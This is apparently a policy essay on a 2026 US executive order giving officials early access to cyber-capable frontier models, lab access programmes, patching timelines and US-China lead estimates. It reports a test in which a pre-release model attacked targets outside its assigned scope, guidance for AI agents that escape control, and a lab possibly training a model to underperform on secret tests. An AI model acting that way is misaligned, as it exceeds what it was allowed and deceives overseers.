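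The second was a voluntary framework for developers. A participating lab can ask whether a model it is developing will count as covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

Under the order's text, as published in the Federal Register, the government can have a covered model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. Many reports instead describe the 30 days as a wait before public release. Semafor, for example, wrote that labs should submit their most powerful models "30 days before releasing them". The order sets no minimum time between giving a model to partners and releasing it to the public. If a lab gives the government a model on 1 March and officials use all 30 days, the partners get it on 31 March, and the lab could release it to everyone on 1 April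 or keep it restricted for a year. The order therefore sets aside time for officials to review a model but guarantees hospitals and banks no time to repair their systems before its public release.

Section 3 ends with a clause saying that it can't be read to authorise a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The clause applies only to that section, so officials keep their powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic's models.

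Section 2 of the order covers defenders, and most of its deadlines fell on 2 July. CISA had to help state and local authorities get better cyber tools, along with operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The tools can include covered frontier models "where appropriate", but the order doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate or how a hospital would apply.

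The Treasury also had to lead a clearinghouse for software flaws, which companies can join voluntarily. Suppose 40 banks use the same model to scan the same free login software. They may all find the same flaw and report it to the volunteer who maintains the software, who then has to read 40 reports of one bug. A clearinghouse could divide up the scanning beforehand, check that the flaw is real, rank it against others and help get the patch to everyone who needs it. In July, the Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested money for this in its 2027 budget. It also warned that a large federal store of threat data and details about models could attract attackers.

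### From draft to practice

The order Trump signed differs from the draft he dropped in May mainly in the length of the government's review. Under the draft, labs would have submitted models up to 90 days before public release, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). Industry representatives objected that this would delay their products. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the order, says the cut to 30 days was probably a good change, because 90 days is longer than a product cycle.

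The draft's 90 days and the signed order's 30 days may also end at different points. If the 90 days ran until public release, they could have included the time when only trusted partners had the model. Under the signed order, the partners' access period is added to the 30 days. The public could still wait a long time if a lab and the government both wanted that.

The first prominent test came before officials had finished the framework. On 26 June, two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to release the model to everyone, but at the government's request it started with a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" in a post. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

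The restricted period lasted only about 12 days. The order gives officials early access and a say in choosing partners, but it has no step at which they approve a public launch. In this case, they still influenced when everyone else could use the model.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites this episode as evidence that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only. The left-leaning think tank accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to a president imposing such restrictions in secret and without explicit authority from Congress. In one of its hypotheticals, officials name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee.

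No law required OpenAI to accept the government's request, but the company had just seen Commerce force a competitor's models offline and had good reason to think refusing would hurt it. A licensing law could have protected OpenAI better than this informal arrangement, because Congress could have required published criteria, a deadline and a right to appeal. The think tank wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and judicial review.

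### The August framework

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a White House official said the government had finished the framework by its deadline. Officials explained it to companies in a closed meeting on 4 August. The invited companies included Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to Reuters, as cited in UDN's *美AI新框架！「開放權重模型」免安全測試 陸企模型也適用*.

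Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people familiar with that meeting. The framework covers only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber capabilities, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news agency report based on American press accounts. The government and the labs could disagree about which models are state of the art, though the sources expected models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to qualify.

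Open-weight models, including Chinese ones, are exempt from the US tests, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Chinese labs were unlikely to give the NSA unreleased models anyway. The exemption is harder to defend for American open-weight models, which nobody can recall and which defenders and attackers get at the same time. Xinhua reports that officials may extend the tests to open-weight models if their capabilities jump. However, the model that made the jump could already be public by then.

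Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended the voluntary approach at a security conference in Las Vegas. He wanted a "flexible" structure in which industry and government share information, and said that formal regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the process. That is a fair objection to writing a fixed list of tests into law, but it doesn't rule out a law that requires testing and lets experts update the tests.

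Later that month, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". He didn't say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*) or whether the early-access arrangement was fully running (ExecutiveGov, 2026, *Tim Kosiba*). "All the models" is much broader than the covered models in the order, partly because the NSA wants to use AI as well as test it. In a separate memorandum in June, the president told defence and intelligence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff.

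The NSA's other work gives it mixed incentives. A flaw that a model finds in widely used software should be fixed, but until it is, the agency could use it to break into a foreign network. The order allows limits on how officials use a model during the review, but it has no rule about what they must do with flaws they find.

### The dispute over secrecy

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to Britain, whose AI Security Institute depends on American labs for early access.

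A coalition of critics from both the left and the right wants the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that secrecy helps large companies, which have read the rules, while officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small lab that can't see the rules can't easily plan a release around them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that outsiders couldn't tell how the government judges the safety of advanced models.

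A Semafor columnist agreed that secret tests don't inspire confidence, but thought there was little to hide yet, because nobody can certify a model as "safe" the way regulators certify cars. In his view, the scheme is mainly useful for giving the government a head start on new offensive and defensive capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

He is right that the test questions should stay secret. If a lab knew them in advance, it could train a model to do badly on those tasks and avoid designation, and a foreign government could learn what worries the NSA. But officials could keep the questions secret and still publish the rules on who may become a trusted partner, how long each step takes and how a lab can challenge a decision.

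In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. She wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to act as outside assessors. They have secure buildings and experts, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies. Under her proposal, the government would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

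Her assessors would be independent of the labs but less independent of the government, since they already work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could catch technical errors but might hesitate to challenge the agency in public. The published criteria would probably help a hospital or small security firm more than the assessors would, because it could at least find out whether it qualifies.

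### The NSA or CAISI

Before the order, CAISI did most of the government's testing of unreleased models. According to ExecutiveGov, developers often gave it versions with fewer safeguards or none, so its staff could measure the models' capabilities rather than their refusals. Mediafax's *SUA vor testa modelele AI înainte de lansare* reported in May that OpenAI had given the government GPT-5.5 before its public release.

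Trump's order gave CAISI only a minor role. Officials have to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, when they build the benchmark and the framework. But NIST isn't among those the NSA's director must consult about designating a particular model.

About a week after Trump signed the order, a Wall Street Journal report described the struggle behind it. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, the version in Hindustan Times, reports that Cairncross and others had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect. Some officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI and other companies argued for preserving CAISI's power. David Sacks was more worried about delay than about which agency was in charge, and warned that overzealous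 testing by anyone could slow releases.

CAISI was already in a weak position. In April, the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the model offline, but that its findings had little influence on the decision. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities in their latest models and CAISI with none.

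There are good reasons to let the NSA lead the testing of models' hacking skills. It can compare those skills with what foreign spies already do, and it has the classified data and computers that a secret benchmark requires. CAISI has strong technical staff, but it is small and no lab has to follow its advice. Unlike the NSA, though, CAISI tests for biological and chemical dangers, which the order's benchmark leaves out, and as a civilian agency it could share its results with the public and other researchers. If the NSA takes over and CAISI publishes nothing, customers will have to rely on the labs' own claims for more of the information they need.

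The two bodies can work together. In October, they and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that escape control during training or testing, including limits on network access and plans for shutting the agents down. Labs should report such incidents to both CAISI's successor, CAISSI, and the NSA's AI centre, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The two bodies could also divide testing before release, with the NSA running secret cyber tests and the civilian centre publishing as much as it safely can.

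In November, however, two former officials told the Associated Press that the civilian centre's staff now had to report informally to a White House office. La Nación carried the story as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, which also reports that the centre still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Some critics fear that politics will affect the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

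### OpenAI's tiers and partners

The labs' programmes reach many more defenders than the government's framework does. OpenAI set out the principles for its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026). The more powerful or permissive a model is, the more the company wants to know about the person using it.

OpenAI grants access in tiers, from ordinary users who want to secure their own code up to organisations that can protect many others. It considers an applicant's identity, purpose and security, and how much good the access could do. Users with stronger access may have to make legal declarations, commit to basic security measures and report abuse. The company monitors their use and compares suspicious activity with intelligence about known attackers. If it finds a problem, it can cut a user's quota, demand a new identity check, move the user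 to a lower tier or close the account.

OpenAI also launched Daybreak this year, which has two levels. Daybreak Blue uses the company's mainline models for common defensive work. Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised cyber models for more sensitive jobs, such as penetration testing, in which a hired team breaks into a client's systems to find weaknesses. By September, OpenAI counted thousands of defenders at 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces.

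In August OpenAI expanded a programme for firms that defend other companies. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* lists 16 partners. Nine sell advice and services: Accenture, IBM, Capgemini, Cognizant, EY, KPMG, PwC, NCC Group and SpecterOps. The other seven are technology companies: Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos, Akamai, Fortinet and Cloudflare. Partners can use the models on clients' systems, but clients don't get access to the models themselves.

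This lets OpenAI vet 16 firms instead of all their customers, and the firms already know those customers' systems. The disadvantage is that no fixed set of protections applies everywhere. Identity checks, limits on what the partner may test, logs and human oversight depend on the job. A client therefore has to ask what the partner records, who can read it and when the partner deletes it, because an attacker could use the log of a penetration test to break into the client's systems.

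OpenAI gives priority to defenders who protect many others, and among the major sectors it is starting with finance. This makes sense when one repair to a widely used product protects thousands of customers, but it helps less when a weakness is only in how one organisation has set up its equipment. OpenAI acknowledged in April that many small hospitals, schools and water utilities can't run frontier models themselves. It planned to reach them through security firms, industry bodies and programmes that CISA supports.

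The $1 billion that OpenAI promised in September is partly an answer to this. The company wants defenders to use the subsidised access by about March 2027, starting in the United States. Water and power companies, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers come first. OpenAI is also running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which provides shared cyber defence to thousands of public bodies. The pilot combines access with training but starts with a small group. Organisations abroad have to wait until OpenAI extends the offer to partner countries.

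### Anthropic's restricted models

Anthropic separates its users mainly by giving them different models. Fable 5 is the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026), while Anthropic gives Mythos itself only to partners it has vetted under Project Glasswing.

The separation is simple, but it leaves a large gap in access. A company outside Glasswing may have the same need as one inside and still have only the public model. OpenAI's tiers can narrow this gap by giving less qualified applicants some extra access, though OpenAI then has many more users to monitor.

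Government decisions can override either arrangement. The June export controls on Fable and Mythos showed that a hospital could pass every test a lab sets and still lose access.

### A water utility and one flaw

A hypothetical water utility illustrates how access can lead to a repair. It serves 9,000 people and has one computer technician. Customers pay their bills on its website, and engineers use a remote-access system to adjust pumps from home.

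The technician can apply directly through OpenAI's Daybreak website, ask to join the MS-ISAC pilot, or hire a security firm that already has access. CISA may also be able to help under the June order. To apply directly, she has to prove who she is, confirm that the utility owns the systems she wants to test, and accept OpenAI's rules and monitoring. If she hires a firm, she signs a contract that sets out what it may test, and she sees only the firm's findings.

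Suppose OpenAI approves the utility for Daybreak Blue and the utility gets a trainer through the pilot. The technician copies the website's code and the remote-access system's settings. She leaves the live pump controls out of the test, because a mistake there could interrupt the water supply.

The model reports 30 possible problems. The technician and the trainer find that 22 are duplicates or harmless, seven are minor and one is serious. The remote-access system still accepts a password that its installer set years ago. They confirm this on a spare device rather than the working system. That night, the technician removes the old account and limits remote access to the utility's own laptops. She then checks that the engineers can still reach the pumps and that the old password no longer works.

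She could do all of this herself because the mistake was in the utility's own settings. If the flaw had been in the manufacturer's software, she would have had to report it, disconnect the system if possible and wait for a patch. The Treasury's clearinghouse could then help by telling the manufacturer how many other utilities use the product and getting the patch to all of them, though each utility would still need someone to install it.

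OpenAI describes similar work at real utilities. After recent attacks on American water systems, it offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help. According to the company, teams reviewed code and settings, confirmed what they found, wrote patches and checked the fixes without interrupting the water supply. OpenAI does not name any of the utilities or say how many flaws were repaired.

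The technician in the example didn't need a covered frontier model, because Blue runs on OpenAI's mainline models. Early access, as the order defines it, would have helped her mainly if the manufacturer's engineers had received the new model first and fixed the product before anyone attacked it.

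## Does early access put defenders ahead of attackers?

A manufacturer can fix a product before anyone attacks it, but its customers are safe only once they install the fix. Early access therefore puts a defender ahead if

*wait for access + time to find + time to fix + time to install < lag,*

where the lag is the time attackers need to get a model about as capable as the defenders' one. Labs and governments control the wait. The software's maintainers have to write the fix, and everyone who runs the software has to install it.

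### How long the window lasts

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) is the best public measurement of the lag between closed and open-weight models. The institute tested two open-weight models, which attackers can use without safeguards. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones suited to someone with ten years in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model five months older.

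The testers also ran the models in a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older, while DeepSeek's model did worse than a closed model seven months older. Based on the results for GLM-5.2 and the short tasks, the institute estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

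The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. One attempt at the network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar with DeepSeek's model, so an attacker with a weaker model can afford to fail more often. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

The closed models in this comparison all came out before April 2026, when Mythos and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that the institute had seen. The institute warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will repeat those jumps. The Decoder reported that in a later joint test with CAISI, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. The test used 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and measured how far each model got towards a working attack.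 CISO Community (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, estimated in July that open-weight models might match the frontier within 9 to 12 months. Defenders may therefore have a head start of more than seven months on the flaws that only a model like Mythos can find.

Early access may no longer give defenders a head start on easier flaws. Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, used a mix of models and security tools to examine 3,915 open-source projects in two months. It counted 14,090 confirmed flaws, nearly all of them new. Almost every model it tried, including the open-weight ones, could find real flaws. The firm sells security products and counted the flaws itself, but the result fits with Sasha Baker's point that attackers can do serious harm without a frontier model.

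### The calculation in days

Suppose the lag is four months, or about 120 days. A partner gets a new model and finds a serious flaw in a widely used program within a week. The maintainer writes a patch in two weeks, the average Anthropic reported in May for serious flaws that Mythos found. A company that runs the program then takes 90 days to install the patch.

That last figure, ninety days, is realistic. ENISA surveyed firms that manage IT systems for other organisations, and 45 per cent of them took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). The typical firm in the survey therefore took only a little less than ninety days.

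The repair takes 111 days in all. The table shows how much time is left if partners get the model immediately, and how much is left if the government first keeps it for the full 30 days that Order 14409 allows.

| | Lag of 4 months (120 days) | Lag of 7 months (210 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Partners get the model at once | 9 days to spare | 99 days to spare |
| Partners get it after a 30-day review | 21 days late | 69 days to spare |

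The review takes up a quarter of a four-month window, which in this case is enough to make the company late. With a seven-month window, the company can go through the review and still be on time. The government could avoid the delay altogether by testing the model while the first partners are already using it, but officials would then have less chance to stop a partner from getting a model that turns out to be unsafe.

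Defenders lose less than 30 days if attackers' models depend on copying the new one, because the review then delays the attackers too.

Two weeks is probably optimistic for a patch. When Anthropic gave that average, maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them, so the average left out the slow repairs. Researchers normally give a maintainer 90 days before they publish a flaw. If the maintainer needs all 90, the repair takes 187 days. The company then misses a four-month window by more than two months, and meets a seven-month one only if there is no review.

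Installation takes most of the time in the first version of the example, and a better model does little to shorten it. A company that could install patches in two weeks would need only 35 days in total. Even with a 30-day review and a four-month lag, it would finish almost two months early.

### What defenders have found and fixed

*AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, which CERT-EU published in April, argues that defenders who adopt AI systematically "can gain real ground". CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, has since tried this out with ENISA. The two bodies used several frontier models to review 27 software projects, and maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws. According to OpenAI, which supplied some of the models, the maintainers confirmed 95 per cent of those, or about 84, as genuine.

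This is good evidence that the models' reports were worth reading, at least the ones that reached maintainers. But Techzine's *Why open source faces its biggest security threat in 2026* reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, found only four legitimate flaws among 30 that a frontier model had flagged. Differences in the models, the software and the amount of human checking beforehand could all explain the contrasting results.

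OpenAI doesn't say how many of the roughly 84 flaws maintainers have fixed. For a smaller project, it does say that all four flaws ENISA found in software used by EU institutions now have fixes. The worst was in a program for tracking security flaws. The program didn't check whether an account-recovery link had already been used, so an attacker could reuse the link to take over the account, according to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*.

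CERT Polska, Poland's national team for responding to cyberattacks, found six flaws in RouterOS, the software on MikroTik's network routers. The team used two OpenAI models through a programme for governments. CERT Polska's *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited. Immediate update recommended* (2026) describes the method. The team built an isolated laboratory of MikroTik machines and chose which parts of the software to examine. An AI agent set up the machines, compared versions of the software and wrote scripts to check for flaws. It was especially good at testing what happened when steps in a connection were skipped, repeated or done in the wrong order. People then confirmed every finding on a real system. Preparing the laboratory and verifying the results took the most human effort.

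An attacker can combine two of the flaws to take complete control of a router that accepts remote logins from the internet. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stop the attacks it had seen. But the attacks had begun by 2 September, one day before the patched versions came out, according to eSecurity Planet's *MikroTik RouterOS Vulnerabilities Actively Exploited via SSH* (2026). CERT Polska doesn't explain how the attackers knew about the flaws, which they may have found independently.

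The Polish team had early access and good researchers, but attackers still reached some routers first. Without the team's work, though, the fix would probably have come later and attackers would have had more time. MikroTik also sent a warning to the phone of everyone who had its app, which it had never done before. CERT Polska does not say how many routers were then updated.

Anthropic's restricted release has produced the largest numbers. By 2 November, its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had examined 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 per cent of those they examined. Anthropic and the firms had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and maintainers had released patches for 629 of the reported flaws, or about 12 per cent.

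In June the dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws and patches for 97 of them, or 6 per cent, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. That share has since doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch has tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Maintainers released roughly 25 patches a week in that time. At that rate, they would need more than three years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

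The real backlog may be smaller. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some are false alarms, and Anthropic can miss fixes that maintainers release quietly. Many reports are also recent. But Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, which it says doesn't guarantee that many users have installed the fix.

In the spring, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they couldn't check. He also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has partly answered the complaint about trust. For findings that it has reported or plans to report, it now publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details. Once Anthropic releases the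 details, outsiders can use the hash to check that it had the finding and hasn't altered it. Until then, they can't judge how serious a flaw is.

Early access has worked best for organisations that own the code they examine. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as in an earlier version with an older model. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses in the spring, its customers used a weaker, publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes their speed largely to companies fixing their own code rather than waiting for volunteers. These results support giving new models first to the companies that write widely used software, though the second example suggests that many of them can make progress without a restricted model.

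### How a patch can help attackers

Once a patch is released, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, then write an attack on machines that still run the old version. CERT Polska published its warning early because people had already reconstructed some of the RouterOS flaws this way.

AI makes the comparison much cheaper. The Atlantic Council cites an Anthropic experiment in which Mythos turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. Across all known cases of exploitation, the average time from disclosure to attack fell from 2.3 years in 2019 to less than one day in 2026, according to figures from the Zero Day Clock, a tracking project, cited in Security MEA's *AI‑Found Zero‑Days Surge, Forcing Security Model Rethink*. That average excludes flaws that attackers ignored, so it is a poor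 guide to the risk from a typical flaw.

Defenders therefore face two deadlines. They have months to find and fix a flaw that nobody else knows about, but once the patch is public, they may have only hours or days to install it. The company in the worked example would finish nine days before attackers got a comparable model, but it would have spent 90 days exposed to anyone who could work out the flaw from the patch. An attacker may not need a frontier model to do that, because studying a known change is easier than searching a whole program.

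Early access harms slow organisations in some cases but not in others. Suppose 100 companies use the same program. A partner finds a flaw in May and the maintainer releases a patch in June. Sixty companies install it the same day and the other 40 take until September. Without early access, attackers would have found the flaw in December and could have attacked all 100 companies before any patch existed. The quick companies are better off with the June patch. The slow ones face the danger six months earlier, but they would have faced it in December too. The slow companies lose overall if attackers would never have found the flaw, or if the companies would have become much faster at patching by December.

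The security firm VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited about 1 per cent of the flaws that AI discovered (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). A VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was, for now, helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them. This is encouraging, but attackers also ignore most flaws that people discover. The figure also dates from July, before the attacks on MikroTik routers and PHP, and it can't include attacks that nobody noticed.

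### Overloaded maintainers

Many of the programs everyone depends on have only a few volunteers to maintain them, and those volunteers now receive far more reports of flaws. Some of the reports are worthless, but someone still has to read them before dismissing them. According to *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026), the security firm JFrog examined 55 entries that had reached the US government's database of software flaws from a single source and found that AI had made up 54 of them.

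Good reports can burden maintainers more than junk reports, because maintainers have to act on them. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer tool used by many other programs. He said in April that junk was no longer a problem for his project, which had stopped paying rewards for reports. The reports had become better and more numerous, and he expected this "avalanche" to worsen the overload, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Infosecurity Magazine that the change came in the spring, when the labs opened their restricted programmes. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

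A lab can reduce this burden by doing more of the work itself. Brockman says it is an "anti-goal" for OpenAI's own security work to produce more findings that people must check, and he wants AI to write and test the patch as well. A good patch could save a maintainer a lot of time, but people still have to check it, and Help Net Security warns that this checking may itself become a bottleneck. Giving more partners access to the same model could make that bottleneck worse unless those partners also pay for people to review the fixes.

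### Systems that can't take a patch

Some equipment will never get a patch because the manufacturer has gone out of business or stopped supporting the product. Other machines can be patched but can't easily go offline. After attacks on refrigeration systems across the EU this year, ENISA called for better management of obsolete equipment, according to Giornale di Brescia's *Agenzia europea*. A food warehouse can't shut down its cooling for a day, and its owner may not want to replace a system that still keeps food cold.

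Finding the flaw can still help the owner. CERT Polska told people to block outside access to the vulnerable services if they couldn't update their routers immediately. A model might similarly help the warehouse discover that its cooling controls are connected to the internet, so the owner can disconnect them.

Automatic patching would help organisations that take too long to approve updates, but a bad update can shut down the service it was meant to protect. A large company can test the update on spare machines first, but a small one may not have any.

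### Late access and misused access

Wealthy organisations also tend to get access sooner. Clubic reports that even ENISA spent months asking OpenAI for its models and got them in July, while Anthropic's first partners had started using Mythos in April. ENISA could keep asking, and it had experts ready to use the models when they came. But 43 per cent of the IT firms ENISA surveyed hadn't carried out any security assessments in a year. Such firms need staff and a routine for installing updates before a stronger model can help them much, and their customers are exposed in the meantime.

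Labs could shorten the wait by admitting more organisations, but every new partner is another place where access can leak. A criminal who stole a partner's login would have immediate access to the model, and an employee could use a legitimate account to attack someone else. Anthropic and its contractors also hold reports of thousands of confirmed flaws that don't yet have a patch, and a thief who stole those reports wouldn't need the model to find the flaws.

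A model can also misbehave when an honest partner uses it. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off and found that it sometimes attacked targets outside its assigned scope without being asked to. It did so more often than an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The attacks were simulated, but defenders often ask for models with fewer safeguards. A hospital that runs such a model needs to restrict what the model can reach, as CERT Polska did with its isolated laboratory, but it is much less likely than CERT Polska to have someone who knows how.

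### Data that would settle the question

The most useful missing information is when a partner found each serious flaw, when the maintainer released a patch, how many users had installed the patch each week afterwards, and when the first attack occurred. Many software makers already know roughly how many of their customers have updated. Otto reports that the US government has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle under the June order. The clearinghouse could collect this information and publish totals without revealing any unpatched flaw.

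The dates wouldn't prove that early access made the difference, because organisations that apply first may be the ones that patch quickly anyway. OpenAI could test whether it does through its subsidised programme for utilities and local governments. If more of them apply than it can help at once, it could choose the first group at random, and after six months compare how many serious flaws remain in that group's systems and in those of the other applicants.

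The benefit of early access also depends on whether attackers would have found the same flaws. Suppose a program has 1,000 hidden flaws, and defenders and attackers each find 100 of them at random. On average, only ten will be the same, so the defenders' work leaves attackers with 90 flaws to use. If both sides use similar models and look in the same places, the overlap could be much larger. Wiz and Calif separately found the same flaws in PHP, and attackers were using the same combination of MikroTik flaws that CERT Polska found. These are only two cases, and they became well known partly because of the overlap.

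Anthropic could use its existing records to measure the overlap between the flaws its models find and those attackers use. Whenever attackers use a previously unknown flaw in open-source software that its models have scanned, Anthropic could check whether the flaw was on its list and how long it had been there. If it had published a hash for the flaw, outsiders could confirm the match once the details were public. Faster patching could have stopped many of the attacks if most of the flaws used were already on the list, but if hardly any were, fixing even a very long list of flaws would give defenders little protection.

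## How long a lead lasts and what caution costs

According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks has described the United States as "only six to nine months ahead of China" and concluded that "every month counts". Trump puts the lead at a year. A slow enough safeguard could erase a lead that short. To tell whether a particular safeguard would do so, a government needs to know how long the lead is and how much of it the safeguard would use up.

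### What the common figures measure

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent in March. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the scores behind that figure. On the voting website Arena, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the leading Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7 per cent of the Chinese score.

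That percentage means very little, because Arena's scale has no natural zero. If the site took 1,000 points off every model's score, the models would be exactly as good as before, but the gap would be 8.4 per cent. The 39 points are more informative. Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, so the chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model is

*1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56.*

Voters would choose the American model's answer about 56 times in 100. This small difference in how much people like a chatbot's answers doesn't show how many months China needs to catch up, or which model is better at a long engineering job.

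Stanford's other well-known comparison is of private investment, which in 2025 came to $285.9 billion for American AI and $12.4 billion for Chinese AI, a ratio of 23 to one. Heffernan warns that Chinese government funds complicate the comparison. The ratio also depends on whose spending is included. He cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five big American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on infrastructure in 2026, against $102 billion for four Chinese ones, a ratio of about seven and a half to one. Both comparisons measure what a country puts into AI, and a rival that copies well can get similar models for less.

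A third figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months, or 8 index points, behind the best closed ones. This is a gap between open and closed models rather than between countries. The open group includes models from OpenAI and Google, and the closed group includes some from Alibaba. Comparing the two countries gives a similar result, mainly because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

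### The lag between the two countries

Epoch AI has also found that Chinese models have been an average of 7 months behind American ones since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which was then 14 months old. The newest models in the comparison date from December 2025.

For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score and finds the last date when the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. It therefore measures the lag from when American labs surpass a level, which can be long after they first reach it. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 came out on 7 April 2026 and scored almost exactly the same as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. But no American model was clearly better than GPT-5 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro in mid-November, so Epoch's method gives a lag of less than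 five months. It would also be accurate to report a lead of eight months, counting from GPT-5's release.

CAISI (2026) uses a method from school testing to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In April it judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5 and therefore about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because it committed to its tests in advance and included some that aren't public, although CAISI is part of a government that claims to lead in AI.

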